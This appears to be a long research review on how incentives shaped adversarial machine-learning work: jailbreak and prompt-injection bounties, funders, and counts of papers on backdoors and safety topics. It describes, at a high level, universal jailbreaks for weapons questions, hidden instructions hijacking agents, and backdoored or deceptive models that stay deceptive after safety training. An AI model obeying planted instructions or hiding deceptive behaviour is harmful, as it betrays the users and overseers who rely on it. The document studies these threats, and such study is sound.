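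Prompt injection fits the supporters' argument at least as well as jailbreaks do, because the victim is somebody who trusted the system. An agent with access to a person's email can do more harm by obeying a hidden instruction than a chatbot that only writes replies. Khodayari and Acharya confirmed thousands of planted instructions on the open web, which shows that people are attempting these attacks. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public were invited to attack AI models with prompt injections and succeeded more than 60,000 times.

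### Evidence that safeguards improved

If the attention did some good, models should have become harder to break. The main evidence that they did comes from two UK AI Security Institute tests involving requests related to biological misuse. Experts needed 10 minutes to break the first system, but over seven hours and a newly developed universal jailbreak to break the second. The UK government called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

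Measuring expert hours is an advance on the older literature, in which Apruzzese and colleagues had asked for cost estimates that included human effort. But the comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, and search time depends partly on luck and on who is searching. The institute also warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the test doesn't measure whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

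Besides separate classifiers, the UK AI Security Institute credits new safety training and faster work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. This supports the idea that effort improved protection. It is less certain how much published jailbreak research contributed. Public attacks showed developers which weaknesses to fix, and the second system resisted attack until the expert found something new. But developers could have learned much of this from private testing, including the tests that the institute ran with them.

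Results from 2026 are mixed. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours become a less reliable measure of difficulty if a computer can search for jailbreaks. In July the research organization FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

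The four models faced identical conditions, so this comparison is fairer than one between separate tests. It suggests that strong safeguards are possible and that some major developers weren't using them. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defenses that other developers already run. The obvious remedy for companies with weak safeguards is to adopt those defenses, which doesn't require more jailbreak research.

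Progress in defending against prompt injection has been slower. Bengio and colleagues plot the attack success rates that developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell slightly, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly 1 in 15, and an attacker with 50 tries would succeed about 97% of the time. An attacker may get that many tries by planting instructions across many web pages.

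These figures may include some jailbreaks, because Bengio and colleagues use "prompt injection" for inputs designed to circumvent safeguards. The tests also took place shortly after each model's release, before attackers had much time to study it. Still, if research is judged by the harm it averts now, a high and only slowly falling failure rate in systems that people use is a good argument for more research on prompt injection.

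### What a record of visible risks leaves out

Some risks are more likely than others to appear in the record of incidents. Anthropic could detect the spying campaign because the hackers used its service, and it chose to publish its findings. A developer may publish to show that it is vigilant, or keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. When someone misuses a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no logs to examine. A company may also never learn that somebody poisoned its training data. Supporters who treat the lack of recorded gradient attacks as evidence of low risk have to allow for attacks that nobody would have recorded. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to favor threats with real examples, but also to consider hypothetical future ones.

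Their stop sign example poses a harder problem for jailbreak research, where an attacker may also have an easier way to get the same result. A person who wants dangerous help can look for a developer with weaker safeguards, or download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. Davies reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Open-weight models were also less capable, but the UK AI Security Institute cited estimates that they trailed the best closed models by only four to eight months. If a capability becomes available without safeguards that soon, blocking one of the less effective attacks on a closed model may protect very few people.

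The institute answers that safeguards give defenders time. It describes an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can easily use it. Governments and companies could use those months to fix vulnerable software or prepare for new biological threats. This is a reasonable defense of safeguards on the most capable models, but it makes the value of the research depend on how others use the delay, and it gives little support to work on models that are already far behind.

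*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a survey by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that researchers developed many jailbreaks and defenses on earlier models that were worse at refusing harmful requests. It also lists poor transfer to models with strong safety training as a common limitation of attacks on the chat interface. A paper that breaks an old open model may protect nobody, because the attack may not work on newer models and users of the old model can already remove its safeguards.

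Testing on small models can be reasonable because it takes little compute and other people can repeat it. Mia and colleagues ran their own experiments on two such models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that a defense can make an agent's final reply safe while its plans, memory or use of tools remain unsafe. This would matter a great deal in deployed agents, because anyone who scores only the final reply would count the attack as a failure even if the agent had already taken a harmful action. The finding gives developers a specific problem to check for in larger systems, while a higher success rate against an obsolete chatbot usually doesn't give them one.

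## What funders, bounties and employers rewarded, and who defined the harms

The published terms of bounties, contests and grants are the best record of what sponsors wanted, and they only partly support the critics. Anthropic and OpenAI paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and each company chose the forbidden questions that a winner had to get the model to answer. But a foundation's 2025 request for proposals gave backdoors the same priority as jailbreaks, and two US government programs were funding work on robustness and backdoors before ChatGPT came out.

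### What the terms asked for

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited experienced attackers to test safeguards the company had not yet released. It offered to pay for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and nobody succeeded. In February 2025 the company let anyone try for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons, and four contestants got answers to all eight. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced another bounty that May, for CBRN topics only. When it ended, the company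 moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) had a similar design. It offered its top reward for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from an empty chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) made the same offer for GPT-5 the next month, but also required that the prompt not trigger the company's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions instead of ten. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward.

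These conditions are much stricter than the measure in a typical jailbreak paper. If a method works on half of all forbidden requests, the questions are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, it would get answers to all ten questions about once in 1,000 runs. With five questions, it would succeed about once in 32. The bounties therefore gave little direct reward for the small variations that Rando complains about, though writing such papers may have been good practice for competing.

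In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems in its products (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private programs for them on subjects such as biology. OpenAI pays nothing for getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. Prompt injection qualifies if the attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time.

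The largest contests have moved in the same direction. Gray Swan, a startup that tests models for leading developers, runs a public Arena where people compete to break them. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the Arena opened in September 2024, most AI products were chatbots and contestants tried to jailbreak them. The contest of October 2026, Gray Swan's biggest so far, was about prompt injection against agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said the focus changed because companies now deploy agents. This fits the supporters' view that rewards follow deployed systems.

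Grants cover more ground. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* came from a foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, that worries about catastrophic risks from AI. It listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favorites. Four of the favorites came under adversarial machine learning:

- jailbreaks
- backdoors and other stress tests of safety training
- tests of systems for containing an AI that nobody can trust
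- alternatives to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them

Governments have funded other kinds of work. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which funded theory about what makes a model defensible, defenses against many kinds of attack, and realistic tests of those defenses. That year IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI to detect "Trojans", its word for backdoors. Research teams wrote software that inspects a trained model and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology then tested the software on models the teams had not seen, some with backdoors and some without. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants funded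 work to protect the institutions and services that depend on AI, which is a different aim from making a model harder to break.

| Sponsor and program | Dates | Money | Target | What earned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first bounty for universal jailbreaks | Applications to August 16, 2024 | Up to $15,000 | Unreleased safeguards | One method that got detailed answers to all ten questions |
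| Anthropic, public demo | February 3–10, 2025 | $30,000 offered, $55,000 paid | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new filters | Answers to all eight questions, with a larger prize for a universal method |
| Anthropic, later bounty | Ended May 2025 | Up to $25,000 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with updated filters | A verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Applications from July 17, 2025 | $25,000, or $10,000 for using several prompts | ChatGPT agent | Answers to all ten questions |
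| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April to July 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 | GPT-5.5 | One prompt that answered all five questions |
| Gray Swan, Indirect Prompt Injection Black | October to November 2026 | $300,000 in prizes | AI agents | Hijacking an agent through material it reads |
| Open Philanthropy, call for proposals | Closed April 15, 2025 | About $40 million, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million | 21 research areas | A successful proposal |
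| UK AI Security Institute, Systemic AI Safety Grants | Launched October 2024 | Up to £200,000 per project | Society's resilience to AI risks | A successful proposal |
| DARPA, GARD | Announced 2019, ended about 2024 | Research contracts | Robustness to deception | Theory, defenses and ways to test them |
| IARPA, TrojAI | Announced 2019 | Research contracts | Backdoors | Software that picks out the models with backdoors |

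### Money for the neglected topics

None of the developers' bounties in the table paid for data poisoning, backdoors or theory, at least partly for practical reasons. Bounties suit flaws that strangers can find by typing inputs into a model, and a company is unlikely to let strangers tamper with the training data of a model it plans to sell. A proof that a defense works against every attack in some class is also not a bug that someone can report.

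The grants and contracts did pay for some of this work. TrojAI was entirely about backdoors, and GARD included theory. Open Philanthropy put backdoors among its favorite areas, but specifically wanted researchers to plant a backdoor in a model that had been through safety training, then check whether standard methods could find or remove it. The backdoored model stands in for one that behaves well in tests and badly later. None of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas is specifically about stopping an attacker who slips bad data into a public dataset. A method for detecting backdoors might work in both cases, so the money could still have helped.

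Theory also got some support. One of Open Philanthropy's favorite topics was estimating the probability of misbehavior too rare to find by sampling. If a model does something terrible on one input in ten million, a tester who tries 100,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. Researchers would have to calculate the risk from the model's internal structure. The call also covered theoretical work on why models generalize well or badly, but Open Philanthropy did not mark it as a favorite. Neither topic is the kind of certified robustness studied for image classifiers.

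Some of the largest sums for theory came from outside adversarial machine learning. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million toward AI systems with formal proofs that their risk stays below some threshold. That is more than Open Philanthropy expected to spend on all 21 of its areas. Mathematicians who wanted to prove things about AI could therefore apply for funding, but the program's goal was far more ambitious than a better guarantee for an image classifier.

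Funders did not neglect backdoors. The claim that they neglected older topics is more accurate for ordinary data poisoning and certified robustness, at least among the programs that began after ChatGPT. Funding totals can't settle the question because funders don't break them down by topic. Open Philanthropy, for example, published only a total for the whole call. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving donated $400 million across 226 grants in 2025, more than twice the combined total of the other main donors it lists, and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. These figures cover AI safety as a whole.

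Open Philanthropy is a large enough donor that its staff's backgrounds can influence which research gets done. It wrote that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant as a ranking of what mattered most. This is reasonable, since people judge proposals better in fields they know, but it can also favor topics that evaluators already understand. If few of them had worked on poisoning, good proposals on it might have been less likely to get funded, even though nobody intended to neglect the topic.

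The programs also differed in how long they lasted, which affects the kind of research they can support. Anthropic's public demo ran for seven days, too short for a doctoral student to plan a thesis around, whereas GARD and TrojAI supported teams for years. Open Philanthropy was between the two, offering to fund projects of six months to two years and start-up costs at new university laboratories. Its call closed in April 2025, although late applicants could apply until July if they met a higher bar, according to its *Request for Proposals*.

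When GARD ended, robustness research lost one source of long-term funding. DARPA passed the program's testing tools to the Pentagon's office for data and AI, and later started SABER, which is building a team to attack military AI systems under realistic conditions. So a military agency also moved from theory toward practical attacks. A general demand to know whether deployed systems withstand attacks can explain that move, unlike jailbreak bounties.

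### Small prizes and the jobs behind them

The jailbreak prizes paid poorly for the time they took. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four winners of its demo. The company estimates that the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it, so the average return was roughly $15 an hour, and nearly all of them got nothing. If we count all 13,960 people who tried the demo, the average falls to $5.50 or less. Someone who chose topics by pay might also prefer ordinary software flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI's bug bounty program offered $172,000 for exceptional critical findings in November 2026, more than three times the reward for a universal jailbreak in biology.

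Bounties also recruited people who would never have worked on data poisoning. The best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's community grew to about 15,000, and Kahn reports that the company now has to work to keep them interested, because attacking agents takes more technical skill. If most of these contestants came from outside the field, the prizes added work on jailbreaks without taking much from other topics. That would make the topic more crowded, but critics usually complain that incentives drew effort away from other research.

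The stronger attraction is probably the career benefit of a good result. Gray Swan gives contestants training certificates they can show to others and invites top performers to join its professional testing work. Anthropic gave places in its bounties to people with a record of finding jailbreaks. Its announcement on Constitutional Classifiers included the prize, the winners' names and, at the end, a notice that the company was hiring researchers and engineers to work on "problems such as jailbreak robustness" and other safeguards.

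One job notice shows that there was demand for the skill, but not that the demand was greater than for other skills. Nobody has a count that would show this, because companies take down advertisements when they fill a post and don't publish how many offers they make or to whom. A job in "safeguards" might involve building filters, watching for misuse or attacking models, and an expert on backdoors could be a good candidate for any of these. The claim that hiring favored jailbreaks is plausible but untested. Testing it would require comparable notices from several employers over several years, including those that mentioned poisoning or robustness.

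### What companies had a commercial reason to study

Bounties show what developers wanted from outsiders. Delaney and colleagues examined what three developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were publishing themselves. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each in the category that fitted best. They then asked whether work in each category would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The table shows some of their results.

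| Topic | Papers | Commercial reasons to study it |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Understanding a model's internal workings | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help with rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness | 10 | Avoids embarrassing failures and allows sales for higher-stakes uses |
| Testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators and reassure the public |
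| Safety by design, including formal proofs | 2 | Little benefit for current products |
| Building models with dangerous traits in order to study them | 1 | Little benefit, and may invite regulation or legal liability |

Robustness came third, with ten papers, or 13% of the total. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had good reasons to pursue it and might be doing more than they published, since a paper on how a defense works can also help attackers. Their category covered unfamiliar inputs, such as a stop sign unlike any in a driverless car's training data, as well as deliberate attacks, so we can't assume all ten papers were about jailbreaks.

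The last row is the closest to backdoors. In one example, an experiment led by Anthropic researchers, models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after safety training. A company that runs such experiments takes a risk, because it creates evidence that its own kind of product can go wrong, and after an accident a court may ask why the company didn't act on what it knew. Delaney and colleagues expected progress on this topic, on safety by design and on the safety of interacting AI systems to be slow without support from governments, philanthropists or universities. The next year Open Philanthropy put backdoors among its favorites, which is consistent with trying to fill that gap.

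This record stops in mid-2024, before the bounties in the first table. The numbers are also so small that two more papers on testing would have put robustness fourth. The commercial reasons are the researchers' judgments about what a company would want, made without data on what any company considered. As an account of incentives, it is still more useful than a general suspicion of industry because it predicts different behavior for different topics. By this account, companies have a motive to work on jailbreaks and to leave experiments with planted backdoors to others.

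### How a harm becomes a test question

Someone has to decide what a model should refuse and what counts as an answer before an attack success rate can be measured. Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, which filter what users ask and what the model writes, shows how one company made these decisions.

1. The company's risk framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, describes a dangerous ability. A model has it if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it, compared with what they could do with a search engine.
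2. Anthropic turned this concern into a "constitution", a list of principles about what the filters should allow. Recipes for mustard are acceptable and recipes for mustard gas are not. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives another pair, in which the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.
3. With help from Claude, the company generated a large number of requests and replies that illustrated the principles. It translated some of them, rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the filters on the result.
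4. For its human testers, the company chose ten forbidden questions for the bounty and eight for the demo.
5. In the demo, Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from an internal model that had no safeguards. If the two shared enough detail, the answer counted as harmful.

The best-known result comes from a separate, automated test in which Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude with and without the filters. The filters reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing costs by 23.7%, and the rise in refusals of harmless requests was too small to distinguish from chance.

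The success rate measures how often text gets past a filter, not whether a person could build a weapon, which is the risk the framework addresses. The demo's grader had a similar limitation, since it could count an answer as harmful even if the answer repeated mistakes in the unguarded model's instructions. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem when it noted that a real attacker could test an answer only by trying to follow it, which is much harder than asking a grader.

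The number of contestants who beat the system also depended on how success was defined. Four got past all eight questions, but Anthropic ruled that only one had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline, because the method needed changes between questions and included parts of the final answer. There is no sign that the company used its discretion to save money, since it paid $25,000 more than it had promised. But it wrote the principles, built the filters, chose the questions and judged the winners.

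Public benchmarks can carry a developer's definitions of harm into university research. JailbreakBench, which Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, contains 100 forbidden requests in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. An academic who reports a success rate on it is partly measuring how often a model does what OpenAI forbids, even if another company made the model and OpenAI didn't fund the research. Most of the categories, such as fraud and malware, would probably appear on anyone's list of harms, but researchers who use the benchmark still adopt OpenAI's choice of which harms to count, without any funder asking them to.

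Other programs depended less on a developer's policy to define harm. In TrojAI, the testers had prepared the models and knew which ones contained a backdoor, so they could check whether a detector was right. In prompt injection, what counts as an attack depends mostly on what the user wants. Open Philanthropy's grants were closer to the bounties. Its jailbreak area asked for inputs that produce behavior "the developers clearly tried to prevent", which makes the developer's intention the standard.

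### Harms that few papers address

Critics of these definitions worry that harms outside a developer's list get less attention. The most relevant counts come from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. The researchers used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched.

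Those percentages are shares of all the papers on generative AI, including those unrelated to safety. The study also divides credit among authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, 67 of 1,527 company papers and 217 of 3,578 university papers matched. Elsewhere the study gives lower adjusted totals of 1,272 and 3,140, which would raise the shares to about 5% and 7%.

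The keywords make the figures even less precise. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so one about diagnosing patients could be missed. The keywords probably also matched irrelevant papers, since only 26% of the medical matches and 18% of the finance matches were safety papers. For example, a paper on using a language model to predict share prices would count as a match, even though it has little to do with protecting people.

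Even if we accept the percentages, they are weak evidence that commercial motives caused the gap, because the universities did only slightly better. If the companies had matched the universities' 6%, they would have produced about 26 more papers in five years. Something also seems to keep researchers with no product to sell away from these harms. A lack of data is an obvious candidate, since companies hold the records of how people use their systems. The study attributes the gap to commercial incentives and an "ideology" focused on existential risk, but it doesn't test either explanation.

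Companies may influence academics without paying them, because company papers get far more attention. In the study's data, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22. A student looking for an important topic will read widely cited papers. But we can't tell from these counts whether this drew researchers from poisoning to jailbreaks, because the study put adversarial attacks, data poisoning, misuse and model theft in a single category called privacy and security.

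One finding relevant to jailbreaks is that the researchers' database contained only four papers on moderation and filtering, even though developers were coming to rely on filters to stop misuse. If that is right, researchers publishing openly were paying little attention to a defense that companies used. The count leaves out the technical documents released with new models, where companies describe some of this work.

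The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation sponsored the study. Its lead author works at the AI Disclosures Project, and the study recommends that companies disclose more about how people use their products. Readers who worry that industry money shapes conclusions should have the same concern about this study's backing, but that is no reason to dismiss its counts.

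### Severe harms and shared lists

Developers accused of picking the harms that suited them have a good reply, which is that some harms can't be undone. A company can correct a chatbot's bad financial advice and compensate the customer, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. It makes sense to look for irreversible mistakes before they happen, and to spend more on finding them than the number of past incidents would justify. Concern about weapons also explains the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a person trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions in a row and would get little use from a trick that works once.

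The argument justifies looking hard at weapons, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the field's effort should go there. It also applies to some topics that critics call neglected, because a backdoor in a model that runs part of a power grid could do permanent damage too. Even when a harm is severe, the developer may not be the best judge of whether a test for it is good enough. Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests in general, since companies have a reason to make them easy to pass. They suggest that governments and philanthropists should support such tests regardless of how much companies spend.

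A shared list of forbidden requests also lets people compare results, as the common limit on pixel changes did for image classifiers. Without a shared list, one team can report better protection than another by choosing easier requests.

The bounties did little to help compare developers. Anthropic used ten questions and then eight, while OpenAI used ten and then five, on different models and under different rules. An unclaimed prize at one company therefore doesn't show that its model was safer than the other's. Publishing the questions would make comparison easier, but detailed questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous, and developers could train their models to refuse those particular questions. TrojAI avoided the second problem by having a government institute keep its test models hidden and run every team's software on them. An institute could compare developers in the same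 way using a hidden list of forbidden questions, but someone would still have to choose the questions.

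## What researchers published

If incentives drew researchers away from poisoning, backdoors and robustness theory, their publications should show some sign of it. The best yearly figures are for papers on backdoor defenses, whose annual number grew until about 2023 and then held fairly steady. Research on attacking and safeguarding language models grew much faster. There seems to be no yearly count for certified robustness, or for data poisoning that doesn't plant a backdoor, to compare with one for jailbreaks.

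### Growth and share

People who call a topic neglected may mean that fewer researchers work on it than before, that it makes up a smaller share of the field, or that few newcomers choose it. These measures can move in different directions. In the invented example below, nobody leaves the field or changes topic.

| | Researchers in the field | Working on poisoning | Poisoning's share of the field | Newcomers who chose poisoning |
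|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 40 | 40% | |
| Year 2 | 150 | 45 | 30% | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Year 3 | 250 | 65 | 26% | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Between the second year and the third, poisoning gained 20 researchers and doubled its share of newcomers, but its share of the field fell. The share of newcomers is probably the most relevant figure for a claim about incentives, because prizes and job offers most influence people who are still choosing a topic. But the available data on adversarial machine learning are counts of papers, which don't show when an author entered the field.

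Trends also depend on what a topic is compared with. *LLLMs* (2025) used a language model to find 14,648 papers on the limitations of large language models, dating from 2022 to early 2025. Among the preprints, the share of all language-model research that dealt with security risks rose by 163% in 2023 alone. But research on most other limitations was growing too, so security's share of the limitations papers rose only from about 9% to 11% over the whole period. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the shift toward security look much larger. Neither can show whether work on jailbreaks grew at the expense of work on backdoors, because the survey puts them in the same category.

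### Safety papers at ten conferences

The broadest recent count is in *Whose Safety?*, which Silva and Oduro released in November 2026. They asked whether the growth of AI safety research had brought more attention to the harm AI does to Black people, and concluded that it hadn't. None of the 2,182 safety papers they identified named Black communities in its title or abstract. They had to sort six years of research by topic to establish this, so their data are also relevant to what happened to adversarial machine learning.

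They collected main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. About 76% came from four machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), 21% from three conferences on language processing, and the rest from three on ethics and society. Language models classified the papers in two stages:

1. A cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to keep doubtful papers as safety or ethics, because the next stage could remove a paper but couldn't recover one. This produced 3,172 candidates for safety and 5,202 for ethics.
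2. A related model read the candidates again with longer instructions, rated how central safety or ethics was to each paper, and assigned it a topic. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which the concern was only a side note, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

They then had a model from a different family, Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time in the first stage and 85% in the second, but Cohen's kappa for the second stage was only 0.46. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was low because 77% of candidates passed, so two raters who passed nearly everything would also have agreed most of the time. For the broad topic group, which matters more here, kappa was a reassuring 0.83.

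One of the two researchers also judged all 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the original label in 96. This check can't detect papers that both models got wrong.

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). By 2025 they slightly outnumbered ethics papers. The table shows the topics with the most papers.

| Safety topic | What it covers | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share that mention harm to people |
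|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model works internally | 761 | 2% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its failures | 422 | 22% |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as intended | 398 | 17% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to attack, in language models and agents | 127 | 7% |
| Safeguards | Protections against misuse | 124 | 8% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 113 | 5% |
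| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Testing for harmful, biased or unreliable output | 91 | 26% |
| Twelve other topics | Scheming, control, biological risk, policy and others | 146 | |

Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 246 safety papers (11.3%), compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. One sentence in the abstract was enough to count, but the coding rules excluded general references to harmful content or catastrophic risk, so a paper on stopping chatbots from helping to make a biological weapon might not count. Red-teaming papers mentioned harm to people about three times as often as adversarial robustness papers. This slightly supports the view that the newer red-teaming work is closer to the harms people experience, although mentioning a harm in an abstract doesn't show that the work helps prevent it.

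Silva and Oduro also describe a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while the groups that include red-teaming, robustness, alignment training and safeguards rose from 18% to 60%. These percentages imply that the number of papers on understanding models still grew more than twentyfold, from about 19 of the 34 safety papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025.

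Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they should reason, "almost disappeared", citing a fall in its share of safety papers from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the number of papers went from six to about eight, and the share fell because the rest of the field grew. These figures are not evidence that theorists left, though someone could still argue that theory deserved more of the new researchers.

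### What the categories leave out

The study's 19 safety topics do not include data poisoning or backdoors. The study could count a paper on planting a backdoor in a language model only under another topic, such as red-teaming, and readers cannot separate such papers from the rest using the published totals.

Robustness of image classifiers is missing for a different reason. Silva and Oduro used the narrow definition of safety in AI developers' own risk frameworks, which centers on highly capable systems. They classified attacks on narrow vision models as reliability research and attacks on language models or agents as safety research. If a researcher attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024 with much the same method, the later work would therefore count as new safety research. Some of the growth in the safety count must come from researchers changing targets in this way, but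 the study cannot measure how much.

Silva and Oduro's comparison with an earlier classification shows that the results depend heavily on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller had sorted papers from many of the same conferences and counted robustness as part of safety. Of 1,882 papers that they labeled as safety, only 27% fell into Silva and Oduro's safety class, while 31% fell into reliability and 32% into general machine learning. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and suggest that readers who prefer the broader definition add the reliability class to the safety class. That would restore the older robustness work but also include papers on uncertainty and explanation that have nothing to do with attackers.

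A separate tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. It too uses a DeepSeek model that reads titles and abstracts, so it isn't a fully independent check. The two counts show similar overall trends. In the tracker, safety papers made up 6.1% of the total in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026.

The tracker has 298 papers on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, while Silva and Oduro have 127 and 422. The tracker covers different years and leaves out the language conferences, which probably explains part of the gap. The boundary between the two topics is also vague, since a paper that searches for prompts that break a chatbot could reasonably go under either. The ratio of robustness papers to red-teaming papers is therefore an unreliable basis for an argument.

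In the tracker's data, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. This resembles the critics' account except for which topic took the lead. The early lead meant little because the three conferences accepted at most 48 safety papers in any of those years. Like the larger study, the tracker has no category for poisoning or backdoors.

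A search of the full texts of some 2,300 papers in the tracker found a link to a known safety organization, fellowship or funder in about 600, and 120 of those credited Open Philanthropy. The linked share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The search misses some links, but the results suggest that most of the growth came from people whom safety funders did not directly support, though they may have hoped for that support.

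### Backdoors and other older topics by year

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers proposing defenses against backdoors. All but two came from nine leading security and AI conferences. The review lists the papers by year, so readers can follow one supposedly neglected topic through the jailbreak boom. No year before 2021 had more than three such papers. The last two columns below compare the review's figures with the total number of papers Silva and Oduro collected from the same conferences.

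| Year | Backdoor defenses, nine conferences | The same, without NeurIPS | Backdoor defenses at ICML, ICLR and AAAI | Per 10,000 papers at those three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 19 |
| 2022 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 19 |
| 2023 | 51 | 34 | 13 | 25 |
| 2024 | 48 | 36 | 20 | 27 |
| 2025 | Incomplete | 36 | 21 | 21 |

Abad and colleagues finished before NeurIPS 2025 took place, so a fair comparison excludes NeurIPS from every year. Without it, the number of papers more than tripled between 2021 and 2023 and then hardly changed. ICML, ICLR and AAAI together published one more paper on the topic in 2025 than in 2024, but the three conferences had grown by 38%, so the topic's share fell by about a quarter. The numbers are small enough that seven more papers in 2025 would have kept the share unchanged.

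Backdoor defense grew about as fast as machine learning in general from 2021 to 2025. Papers on it tripled at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while the conferences themselves grew 2.7-fold. It fell behind only safety research on language models, for which the tracker's count at those conferences rose from 31 papers to 744.

The review counts only defenses, so it leaves out new backdoor attacks and other kinds of poisoning. The count also doesn't show how much of the work applied to current systems. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are collections of small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Even if every figure in the table is correct, backdoors in language models may have received little attention.

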